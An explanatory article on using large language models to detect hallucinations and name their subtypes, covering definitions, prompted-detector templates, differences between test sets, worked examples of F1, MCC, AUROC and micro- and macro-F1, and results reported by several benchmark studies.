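# Can large language models detect hallucinations, and can they tell which kind?

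## What hallucination detection asks a model to decide

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes hallucinate, which means they write content that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should be based on. Hallucination detection is the task of finding such content after the model has written it. People increasingly use language models for this task by putting the text in a prompt and asking the model to judge it.

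Take an invented case. A user supplies this passage: "The Harrow Street Library opened in 1912. Fire closed it in 1931, and the city reopened it two years later." The user asks when the library opened, and a model replies:

> The Harrow Street Library opened in 1921. Its architect copied the reading room from one in Vienna.

The model has to decide whether the reply contains an error, where the error is, and what kind it is. This reply contains two errors, one in the year and one in the sentence about Vienna. The year contradicts the passage, while the Vienna sentence is neither contradicted nor supported by it. Deciding whether there is an error is called binary detection, and picking the kind of error from a fixed list is called subtype recognition. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination test sets differ, defines detection by the same three questions, but notes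 that a test can ask about the kind of error only if its labels record one.

### False and unsupported

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into factuality errors, which are statements that conflict with established facts about the world, and faithfulness errors, which are statements that the supplied source or instruction contradicts or does not support. The survey's faithfulness category includes some errors that people would not usually call hallucinations, such as answering a question that the user wanted translated.

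A statement can have either fault without the other. If the architect of the Harrow Street Library really did copy a room in Vienna, the sentence is true but still a faithfulness error, because nothing in the passage supports it. If the passage has a misprint and the library actually opened in 1913, a reply of "1912" is faithful to the passage but factually wrong.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an early real example of a claim that is true but unsupported by its source. A BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London never mentioned the year of the election, but one model's summary correctly gave it as 2016. Maynez and colleagues defend such additions when they improve the summary. They also found that over 90% of the material their summarisers added from outside the source was erroneous, so an unsupported claim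 from those older systems was usually false.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on what the evaluator treats as the truth. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone testing summaries would mark this reply wrong, and someone testing general knowledge would mark it right. If the model answered "221B Baker Street" instead, both evaluators would reverse their marks.

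To fix this, they require the evaluator to state three things in advance: a reference world $W$ that fixes what is true, a view that specifies how much of that world the model has access to, and a policy $P$ for conflicts between sources. For an input $x$, each claim $c$ in the output then gets a value $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which is true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. If the passage is the whole reference world, the year counts as a hallucination but the Vienna sentence does not, because its value is unknown. Test sets that supply a source generally count such a sentence as a hallucination anyway.

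### What a prompted detector receives

A prompted detector is a general language model that gets its instructions to judge a text in a prompt and has had no training for that task. It receives the answer and usually the question. It may also receive a source document, passages that a search step retrieved, or the correct answer. A minimal yes-or-no prompt looks like this:

```
Passage: {source text}
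Question: {the user's question}
Answer to check: {the reply}

The answer is hallucinated if any part of it conflicts with
the passage or goes beyond it. Is it hallucinated?
Reply with one word: True or False.
```

The appendix of *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) contains a working template of this sort. Its definition of a hallucinated answer covers content that is "incorrect, fabricated, or not supported by the evidence", which puts factuality and faithfulness errors under a single True. A subtype prompt has to pull them apart again:

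```
The answer above is hallucinated. Which label fits best?
CONTRADICTION: it conflicts with the passage.
ADDITION: it contains something the passage does not support.
Reply with one label.
```

The library reply deserves both labels and can have only one, a problem that no amount of skill in the detector will fix.

Researchers can also chain the two prompts. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) use questions about company filings and have the detector first decide whether each answer is hallucinated, then pick one of eight subtypes for each answer it flags. A hallucination the detector misses at the first step never gets a subtype, so it counts as a failure at both steps.

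A detector's task depends on the evidence it receives. With only the library reply, it has almost no basis for a judgment, because the prose is fluent, the date is plausible, and general knowledge does not cover an invented library. Once it has the passage too, it can compare the two texts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a real case. A user asked for the average cost of a second-floor addition, and the system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. A judge model that received only this cautious answer found no error in any of three runs. When it also received the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage contained a price range per square foot.

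Kumar and colleagues then tested each judge with and without the source document on 1,100 claims, half of them unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The weakest judge with the document scored well above the strongest without it, even though the most expensive model costs at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

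Giving a model the correct answer turns hallucination detection into something close to matching. *HaluEval*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), is a benchmark that pairs correct answers with hallucinated ones. On 500 of its question-answering pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.645 with the question and answer, 0.852 with background knowledge added, and 0.919 with the correct answer in place of that knowledge. Kumar and colleagues point out that part of the last gain is mechanical, since a correct answer under review repeats the reference. A reference lowers the score when many answers are acceptable. On 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of them erroneous, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.769 with the article and 0.618 with the article plus a good human-written summary. With the summary added, it began to flag correct sentences, probably because the summary did not cover them.

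Even including the question in the prompt can affect the judge's decisions. On HaluEval, the judge's score was 0.145 higher without the question. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when the prompt included the question and 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question leads the model to generate its own answer and compare the given answer with it, but the wording of the two prompts also differed.

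Studies that give the detector the correct answer, as the company-filings work does, measure a different ability from studies that don't. In everyday use, a checker rarely has the correct answer.

Prompted detectors are one of several kinds of hallucination detector. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort detectors by how much access they need to the model that wrote the text. Some methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree. Others use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or look for signs of error in its internal activations, the numbers its layers compute. These methods produce a risk score, and those that need probabilities or activations often can't be used on closed models. A prompted detector needs only text, so it works on any model's output, and it can name the kind of error as well as report that there is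 one. Unlike the other methods, it also tests whether a model can judge a text when asked to.

### How test sets differ

A test set pairs texts with reference labels, the answers researchers use to score a detector. The labels come from people or from how the example was built. Test sets differ in the unit of text to be judged, where the errors come from, and what the labels record.

The unit to be judged may be the whole response, a single claim within it, or a span, meaning the exact words at fault. At response level, the library reply gets one label, which says that it contains a hallucination. At claim level, neither of its two claims is correct, or one of three is correct if whoever splits the reply counts the existence of a library on Harrow Street as a claim. At span level, the targets are "1921" and the words about Vienna, though people may disagree about where each span ends.

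Converting fine labels into coarse ones loses information that can't be recovered. For TRIVIA+, a test set of questions answered from documents that can be very long, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, had people label every sentence and then gave each response the most severe label among its sentences. Under this rule, the library reply would be labeled a contradiction, and nothing in that label would reflect the Vienna sentence. A response with one bad sentence out of twenty also counts as just as hallucinated as a response with twenty bad sentences.

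As for where the errors come from, natural ones are those a model made in ordinary use. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, took 800 pairs of query and response from real chats of 2023, and their labellers found hallucinations in 31.4%. Induced errors are those the test conditions provoke, for instance when researchers withhold the document that a question depends on and collect whatever the model writes anyway. Injected errors are those somebody writes into a text on purpose. That somebody is usually a model: for HaluEval, ChatGPT received a question, the right answer and the relevant knowledge, with instructions to produce something plausible but wrong, such as U.S. Highway 70 for U.S. Highway 60. (Ren and colleagues call this last practice "deliberately induced generation", so the word needs watching from paper to paper.)

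Injecting errors is easy and lets researchers choose the kind of error, but it also leaves superficial clues to which answers are hallucinated. In PHANTOM, the benchmark behind the company-filings study, a model wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers, 15,443 of each. The hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer has 28 words, while half of the faithful answers have 25 or fewer. A detector that flagged every answer of 28 words or more would be right at least three-quarters of the time without reading the filings.

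A model asked to write hallucinations does not always succeed. When Chen, Zhu and Wang requested hallucinations in nine categories, the success rate ranged from 66.3% to 100% by category, so they put every example through a separate check.

Natural datasets are also skewed. TRIVIA+ uses unedited model outputs, but only for questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the known correct answer, a filter meant to catch more hallucinations per hour of labelling. Its 35% hallucination rate is therefore not the rate an ordinary user would see.

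Datasets also differ in their labels. Some record only whether a text contains a hallucination. Others record how the text relates to the evidence (contradicted, not mentioned) or what went wrong in it (a wrong name, a faulty inference). The number of labels and how evenly they are distributed determine the score a detector could get without any skill. Of the 251 hallucinated responses that Ren and colleagues collected, 157 conflict with facts about the world, so a detector that always picks that one of the three labels is right 62.5% of the time.

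A score therefore depends on both the detector and the test set, as Belikova and Rykov argue, and scores from different sets are not directly comparable. An Amazon team showed this in the TRIVIA+ paper by giving one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), the same prompt on four test sets, always with the source text in view. They measured F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms. The last column shows the F1 a detector would get by flagging everything.

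| Test set | Origin of errors | Share hallucinated | Judge's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (question answering) | injected | 50% | 0.825 | 0.67 |
| TRIVIA+ | natural | 35% | 0.694 | 0.52 |
| Dolly | natural | 44.5% | 0.651 | 0.62 |
| RAGTruth (question answering) | natural | about 18% | 0.617 | 0.31 |

(RAGTruth's question-answering part is 29.1% hallucinated overall, but the precision, recall and accuracy in the paper fit together only if the share among the tested answers was about 18%.)

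The judge's F1 is lowest on RAGTruth, but that is also where it most exceeds the last column, the score of a detector that flags everything. On Dolly, the judge barely improves on that detector. The drop from HaluEval to the natural sets cannot be attributed entirely to the origin of the errors, because HaluEval's source passages are also far shorter.

Which of two detectors scores higher can even depend on the benchmark. The same team trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to detect hallucinations. On HaluEval it scored 0.996, far above the prompted judge, which suggests that injected errors carry patterns a trained model can learn. Its lead was smaller on RAGTruth (0.671 against 0.617), and on TRIVIA+ it scored lower than the judge (0.663 against 0.694).

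## How binary scores and micro-F1 are calculated

Studies of hallucination detection report half a dozen scores, and the same detector can do well on some and poorly on others. A single invented detector illustrates all of them here. It reads 100 responses, 30 of them hallucinated, and assigns each response it flags to one of three subtypes, A, B or C. In the table below, rows show the reference label and columns show the detector's answer.

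| Reference label | A | B | C | No hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| No hallucination | 3 | 4 | 2 | 61 | 70 |
| Total | 22 | 9 | 2 | 67 | 100 |

### Scoring the yes-or-no answer

Binary detection ignores the subtypes, so the table reduces to four counts. The detector flags 33 responses, of which 24 are hallucinated (true positives, TP) and 9 are sound (false positives, FP, or false alarms). It misses 6 hallucinations (false negatives, FN) and does not flag the other 61 sound responses (true negatives, TN).

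Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are hallucinated, TP/(TP + FP), here 24/33 or 0.73. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, TP/(TP + FN), here 24/30 or 0.80. Precision ignores the errors the detector missed, and recall ignores its false alarms, so either is easy to push up alone. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{48}{63} = 0.76$$

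True negatives don't appear in this formula, so the detector's F1 would still be 0.76 if it had correctly passed 6,100 sound responses instead of 61. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. If sound responses are the positive class, the detector's actual results give an F1 of 0.89.

Accuracy is the share of the detector's judgments that are right, (24 + 61)/100 or 0.85. Every response counts equally, so the larger class dominates the score, and a detector that never flagged anything would get 0.70 on this set. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall on hallucinated responses (0.80) and on sound ones (61/70, or 0.87), which gives 0.84. It ignores the base rate, however, so it doesn't show how far a user can trust a flag. If only 1% of responses were hallucinated and the detector kept the same two recalls, its balanced accuracy would still be 0.84, but about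 94 of every 100 flags would be false alarms.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}} = \frac{1410}{2155} = 0.65$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the detector's answers and the reference labels. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend it over F1 and accuracy for all binary tasks. In one of their examples, with 91 positive cases and 9 negative ones, a classifier gets 90 of the positives right and every negative wrong. It has an F1 of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, but an MCC of −0.03.

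*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that MCC changes with the base rate and that an extra error can sometimes raise it. The invented detector's MCC would fall from 0.65 to 0.51 if 10% of responses were hallucinated instead of 30%, with both recalls unchanged. Like any single number, MCC also doesn't show whether a detector's mistakes are mostly misses or mostly false alarms.

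### The F1 of flagging everything

A detector that answers "hallucinated" every time has no misses. At base rate $p$, a share $p$ of its answers are true positives and a share $1-p$ are false alarms, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This comes to 0.46 on the invented set, 0.67 when half the examples are hallucinated, and 0.81 when 68% are.

No detector without information can expect a higher F1 than one that flags every response, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. Suppose a detector blindly flags $c$ out of $n$ responses, and a share $p$ of the responses are hallucinated. On average, $cp$ of the flags are right. The denominator of F1 is the number of flags plus the number of real hallucinations, $c + pn$, so the expected F1 is $2cp/(c + pn)$. This rises with $c$, so the best blind strategy is to flag everything.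 *The Dutch Draw* (2022), a general method for finding such baselines, gives the same answer for F1 and its weighted variants. A coin toss is a weaker baseline, with an expected F1 of roughly 0.38 on the invented set.

A published F1 score can be very close to this floor. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could detect errors that another model had injected into some reviews of scientific papers. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half the reviews were hallucinated, so flagging every review would give an F1 of 0.67. GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 0.68 and Llama-3.3-70B (2024) scored 0.34. Yet the two models were about equally poor at telling the reviews apart, with MCCs of 0.21 and 0.20 and accuracies of 0.58 and 0.57. GPT-5.2's F1 was higher because it flagged reviews more freely, catching 89% of the hallucinated ones while Llama caught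 22%.

The baseline F1 from flagging every answer as hallucinated can vary even within one benchmark. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on answers from five models that interpret medical images. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 44.1% to 76.5% across the models, so the baseline ranges from 0.61 to 0.87 depending on the model.

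Lipton and colleagues also show that tuning a detector for F1 makes it flag more responses. If its probabilities are accurate, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half the best F1 it can reach. A detector whose best F1 is 0.76 should flag every response with at least a 38% chance of being hallucinated, including any between 38% and 50%, which are probably fine.

### Detectors that output a risk score

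All of these formulas apply to yes-or-no predictions. For detectors that output a number instead, Li and colleagues' main measure in OpenHalDet is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated response has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

To draw the curve, a researcher uses each score in the test set as the cut-off in turn and plots the recall against the false-alarm rate. AUROC therefore doesn't depend on any particular cut-off, and it doesn't help in choosing one. It also ignores precision, which is one reason Chicco and Jurman (2023) reject it in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) defends AUROC, and includes a proof that F1 falls as the base rate falls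 in a test set of constant size. If the invented detector kept its two recalls, its F1 would be 0.83 with half the responses hallucinated and 0.54 with a tenth. The choice of score mostly depends on its purpose. Comparing detectors across test sets requires a score that doesn't change with the base rate, such as AUROC or balanced accuracy, while deciding whether to switch a detector on requires its precision at the base rate of the traffic it will check.

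A related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, takes precision into account, but its chance level is the base rate, which here is the share of answers that are hallucinated. On one model's answers in the endoscopy benchmark, a method called RadFlag scored 73% on this measure, below the chance level of 76.5%. Its AUROC was 37%, also below chance, which is 50% for that measure.

A prompted detector that replies "True" or "False" has only one cut-off, so its ROC curve is a single point joined by straight lines to the bottom-left and top-right corners. The area under this curve equals the detector's balanced accuracy, which is 0.84 for the invented detector. Comparing that area with the AUROC of a detector that has a full range of scores compares one operating point with a whole curve.

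### Micro-F1 and macro-F1

With several subtypes, each subtype $k$ has its own true positives, false positives and false negatives. Micro-F1 adds these counts up over all subtypes and then applies the F1 formula once. Macro-F1 applies the formula to each of the $K$ subtypes and averages the results:

$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2\sum_k TP_k}{2\sum_k TP_k + \sum_k FP_k + \sum_k FN_k} \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{2\,TP_k}{2\,TP_k + FP_k + FN_k}$$

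Each response has one subtype in a single-label task but may have several in a multi-label task. There, each pair of response and subtype counts as a separate yes-or-no decision, and the formulas stay the same.

In one common situation, micro-F1 is only accuracy under another name. Suppose that every item has exactly one true label and one predicted label, and that the sums cover all the labels. A right answer adds one true positive. A wrong answer, say B for an item that is really A, adds one false positive to B and one false negative to A. With $N$ items and $E$ wrong answers, the pooled counts are $N-E$ true positives, $E$ false positives and $E$ false negatives, so

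$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \frac{2(N-E)}{2(N-E) + E + E} = \frac{N-E}{N} = \text{accuracy}$$

Opitz proves the same identity and treats micro-F1 and accuracy as a single metric. The identity applies to the subtype task of Lin and colleagues, who give the model a sentence already known to be hallucinated and ask it to choose one of nine types. As long as the model picks a type from the list, micro-F1 is the share of sentences it labels correctly.

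Micro-F1 no longer equals accuracy when some errors don't produce both a false positive and a false negative. In this field, the most likely cause is a sum that covers the subtypes but leaves out "no hallucination". A false alarm then adds only a false positive, and a missed hallucination adds only a false negative. The invented detector has 17 correct subtypes, 16 false positives (7 wrong subtypes and 9 false alarms) and 13 false negatives (the same 7 wrong subtypes and 6 misses). Its micro-F1 is 34/63, or 0.54, but including "no hallucination" as a fourth class raises it to 78/100, or 0.78. A refusal or garbled reply also breaks the equality because it adds only a false negative.

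Micro-F1 can also differ from accuracy when a reply can have more than one label. The reply about the Harrow Street Library contained both a contradiction and an unsupported addition. A detector that reports only the contradiction has one true positive and one false negative, so its micro-F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy is 0.5 if each of the two labels is scored separately, and 0 if the whole set of labels has to match.

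Macro-F1 averages the subtypes' F1 scores, giving each subtype equal weight. In the example, F1 is 28/40 for A, 6/18 for B and 0 for C, so macro-F1 is 0.34. Type C has a third of the weight but only three responses. The detector labelled one of them A. If it had labelled that response C, macro-F1 would have risen from 0.34 to 0.46, and micro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.57. Real test sets can also have subtypes with very few examples. In *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, one of the twelve types has only seven test examples, and both the paper's own detector and Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on it.

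Macro-F1 is usually lower than micro-F1 when a detector does worse on rare subtypes, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports an average micro-F1 of 0.89 and macro-F1 of 0.84 on a data set of forest types, but a macro-F1 slightly above the micro-F1 on a data set of dried beans.

Macro-F1 also has a second version, in which some researchers average precision and recall over the subtypes first and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, show that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For the invented detector they agree to within 0.001. But they differ widely if there are 999 errors of type A and one of type B, and a detector labels one A correctly and everything else B. That detector gets 2 of 1,000 answers right and scores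 0.002 on the usual macro-F1 but 0.50 on the other version. Opitz later reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

A third average, weighted F1, counts each subtype in proportion to its number of examples, which makes it similar to accuracy. Ren and colleagues use it for their three types of error in real chats. One type has only nine examples, and the 2025 model Gemma-3-27B scored zero on it but still had a weighted F1 of 0.70 (the macro-F1 would be 0.46).

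### Five subtype scores from one output

The hypothetical detector assigns the correct subtype 17 times, and its score depends on what we divide that number by. The last two columns of this table are baselines. The first keeps the detector's 33 flags but labels them all A, the most common subtype. The second gives every response in the set the same answer, chosen to score as high as possible.

| Subtype score | Calculation | Detector | Its flags, all labelled A | One answer for everything |
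|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of caught hallucinations | 17/24 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Share of all hallucinations | 17/30 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Micro-F1, counting false alarms | 34/63 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Micro-F1, "no hallucination" as a class | 78/100 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1 over A, B and C | (0.70 + 0.33 + 0)/3 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Dividing by the 24 caught errors measures how well the detector names errors, separately from how well it finds them. But the score then depends on which errors the detector caught. A detector that flagged only one blatant type A error and labelled it correctly would score 1.00, and two detectors will rarely be scored on the same errors.

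Dividing by all 30 hallucinations scores every detector on the same set. Chen and colleagues define subtype accuracy this way in the company-filings study, so a missed hallucination counts as a wrong subtype. But false alarms don't lower the score, so a detector that flagged all 100 responses and labeled them all A would score 0.60, higher than the real detector.

Micro-F1 over the three subtypes penalizes both misses and false alarms, and the blind strategy's score drops to 0.28. Adding "no hallucination" as a class gives the most favorable score in the table, because 61 of the 78 correct answers are sound responses that the detector did not flag, which involve no subtype.

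Ren and colleagues and Lin and colleagues instead give the model every hallucinated item, tell it that the item is hallucinated, and ask only for the type. The invented detector would then also have to classify the six errors it missed. If its other labels stayed the same, its score could be anywhere from 17/30 to 23/30, or 0.57 to 0.77. The missed errors may well be the hardest to classify, so its 0.71 on the caught errors is a poor guide to where in that range it would score.

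### Comparing detection with subtype recognition

Subtracting a subtype score from a binary score does not reliably measure how much harder it is to name the error, because the difference depends on how the subtype score is calculated. For the same output from the invented detector, the difference is 0.22 with micro-F1 over the three subtypes, 0.42 with macro-F1, and −0.02 with "no hallucination" as a class.

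Part of the gap is built into the arithmetic. Binary F1 is 2 × 24/63 and micro-F1 over the subtypes is 2 × 17/63. When both scores cover the same single-label responses, and each flag carries one subtype, it is always true that

$$\text{micro-}F_1 = \text{binary } F_1 \times \text{share of caught errors named correctly}$$

Micro-F1 can therefore never be higher than binary F1, and it is lower whenever the detector gives a detected error the wrong subtype. The gap also depends on the number of subtypes. A detector with a binary F1 of 0.76 that chose subtypes at random would average a micro-F1 of about 0.25 with three subtypes and 0.08 with nine, though it would be unable to identify subtypes in either case.

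When the two scores cover different items, even knowing which is higher does not show whether detecting hallucinations or naming their type is harder. On single sentences in *HalluPeer*, GPT-5.2 had a binary F1 of 0.71 and a micro-F1 of 0.31 for the type. On real chats in Ren and colleagues' study, Gemma-3-27B had a binary F1 of 0.62 and a weighted F1 of 0.70 for the type. Both studies scored detection on all items but type only on the hallucinated ones. They also used different averages and different numbers of types, nine in *HalluPeer* and three in Ren and colleagues' study. The scores therefore do not show that naming errors is harder than finding them in peer reviews and easier in chats.

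A fair comparison uses the same responses for both tasks, states the denominator for the subtype score, and includes a trivial baseline for each task. The hypothetical detector classifies 85 of 100 responses correctly, while never flagging any would get 70 right, so it achieves half of the possible improvement over the baseline. Of the 24 errors it caught, it names 17 correctly, while always answering A would get 16 right, so it achieves an eighth of the possible improvement. This is much better evidence of a weakness in naming than the gap of 0.22, although with 24 errors, one more correct label would raise the eighth to a quarter.

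Always giving the same answer is the easiest baseline to beat. *PARALLAX* (2026) also compares every AUROC above 0.85 with that of a classifier that sees only a numerical summary of the text. On HaluEval and a medical test set, that classifier beat a detector called DRIFT, whose AUROC had looked impressive. The same check would make sense for subtypes, since injected errors of different kinds may also differ in length or wording.

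Finally, a pooled score should be reported with the score and number of examples for each subtype. *HAD* (2025), which presents detectors trained to classify hallucinations, reports precision, recall, F1 and number of examples by subtype. For one subtype with 40 examples, its largest model had a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 49.3%. The model found 35 of the 40 errors of that kind, but it was wrong about half the times it applied that label.

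## Deciding whether a text contains a hallucination

In 2023, most language models were at or near chance when asked to spot hallucinations that ChatGPT had written on purpose. Li and colleagues tested eleven models for HaluEval, showing them a question with an answer, a dialogue with its next reply, or a news article with a summary, and asking whether the last part contained a hallucination. They chose at random between a sound version and a hallucinated one, so a model that always gave the same verdict would be right about half the time. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was right on 62.6% of the answers, 72.4% of the replies and 58.5% of the summaries. Claude 2 did better on answers (69.8%) and worse on replies (64.7%), while GPT-3 stayed between 49% and 51% on all three. Alpaca, a small open model, was right on only 6.7% of the answers, which is so far below chance that it probably failed to give usable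 verdicts at all.

When ChatGPT misjudged answers and summaries, it usually failed to flag a hallucination. It missed 3,109 of the roughly 5,000 hallucinated answers and 3,868 of the roughly 5,000 hallucinated summaries, for a recall of about 38% and 23%. Of the missed summaries, 3,106 contained statements that were factually true but conflicted with the article. That count also depends on how common such summaries were in the test, but later models have trouble with the same kind of error.

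HaluEval also has a natural part, made of 5,000 ChatGPT responses to ordinary user requests. Human labellers found hallucinations in 19.5% of them, even though Li and colleagues had picked requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied most. Never flagging anything is right 80.5% of the time here, and no model in the main comparison reached that figure. ChatGPT scored 79.4%. Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon scored between 19% and 20.5%, about what they would get by flagging everything. (Elsewhere in the same paper, ChatGPT's score on this set is 86.2%, with no explanation of the difference.)

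### Errors from real conversations

Ren and colleagues built a test set called AuthenHallu from 800 query-response pairs, taken from 400 real conversations between people and 25 models between April and August 2023. They kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges, and dropped unsafe ones and topics such as fiction and code, where correctness is hard to judge objectively. They then took the most typical conversations from each remaining topic. The hallucination rate is 31.4% overall, but reaches 60% for questions about numbers and for questions about dates.

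Six open models then judged each response using the user's query, but no source document, search results or correct answer. The accuracy column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with the earlier exchange shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B (2025) | 0.633 | 0.645 | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.771 |
| Gemma-3-27B (2025) | 0.539 | 0.721 | 0.617 | 0.601 | 0.719 |
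| Qwen-2.5-7B (2024) | 0.539 | 0.498 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 0.544 | 0.490 | 0.516 | 0.481 | 0.711 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.569 | 0.458 | 0.508 | 0.485 | 0.721 |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 0.620 | 0.279 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.720 |
| Flag everything | 0.314 | 1.000 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.314 |
| Flag nothing | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.686 |

The best detector, Qwen-3-32B, found 162 of the 251 hallucinations and raised 94 false alarms. Its F1 of 0.639 is well above the 0.478 for flagging everything, but three other models beat that baseline by four points or less, and Mistral-7B fell below it. Five of the six models were only two to four points more accurate than a detector that never flags anything. Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-7B had almost the same accuracy, differing by one response, but Gemma found 181 hallucinations and raised 155 false alarms, while Mistral found 70 and raised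 43.

Ren and colleagues combined models by majority vote, but the best combination reached an F1 of 0.627, lower than Qwen-3-32B alone. This suggests that the models tend to make the same mistakes.

They also tried showing each model the first exchange of a conversation when it judged the second. F1 fell for five of the six models and rose slightly for Qwen-3-32B. The prompts for the first exchanges stayed the same, so all of the change comes from the other half of the items, where the effect must be larger than the table shows. Llama-3.1-8B changed most. Its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.61, but its precision fell from 0.54 to 0.39, so it was simply flagging more responses. Perhaps an error in the first response sometimes led it to flag the second.

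The newest of these detectors date from spring 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Kumar and colleagues' 2026 tests included much newer models, but the task was to judge whether a document supported a claim, which no model can know without seeing the document. The results therefore don't show how well a current model would do on AuthenHallu, where general knowledge is often all a model needs.

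#### Naming the kind of error

Ren and colleagues' separate naming task is to identify which kind of hallucination a response contains. The response conflicts with the user's request in 85 cases, with itself or the rest of the conversation in 9, and with facts about the world in 157. Always choosing the last kind would be right 62.5% of the time and give a weighted F1 of 0.48.

Gemma-3-27B scored 0.70 at naming the kind of hallucination, clearly better than always giving the same answer. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.58, Llama-3.1-8B 0.54 and Mistral-7B 0.49. Qwen-3-32B was the best at finding hallucinations but scored only 0.41 at naming their kind, worse than always giving the same answer. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.17. Voting did not beat Gemma here either. Showing the models the earlier conversation lowered Gemma's score to 0.65 and Llama-3.3-70B's to 0.51, although one of the three kinds is partly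 about conflicts with that conversation.

Most models scored highest on conflicts with facts, but so would a detector that gave that answer every time. Its F1 would be 0.77, and only Gemma, at 0.79, did better. This weakens Ren and colleagues' conclusion that models are relatively good at recognising such conflicts.

### Translation and paraphrase

Detection is easier when the model can compare two short texts. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) gave models a sentence and two paraphrases or translations of it, exactly one of which contained a hallucination, and asked which one. Guessing would score about 0.5. A version counted as a hallucination if it did not follow from the original. If the original is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold and windy" is a hallucination, but "it is cold" is not. People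 wrote most of the errors, for example by changing a number, a name or a tense.

Llama-3-70B (2024) had an average F1 of 0.86 over six prompt wordings on English paraphrases and 0.76 on Swedish ones. Mixtral-8x7B scored 0.81 in English and 0.83 in Swedish. On translations between English and French or German, both models scored between 0.74 and 0.87 when the prompt was in English. Prompts in French or German usually lowered scores. For example, on translations from German, Llama-3-70B averaged 0.77 with English prompts and 0.69 with German ones.

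Larger models did not always score higher. On English paraphrases, Llama-3 scored 0.51 with 8 billion parameters and 0.86 with 70 billion, but the larger Mixtral scored 0.63 and the smaller one 0.81. The larger Mixtral often answered that both texts were hallucinated, or neither, which counts as wrong.

Prompt wording could matter more than model size. Llama-3-8B scored between 0.35 and 0.44 on English paraphrases when the prompt asked which version was a hallucination, and 0.87 when it asked which version supported the original. The sentences were the same, so an inability to compare them cannot explain most of the failures under the first wording. A prompt that defines the task in plain terms may be a better test than one that relies on the word "hallucination".

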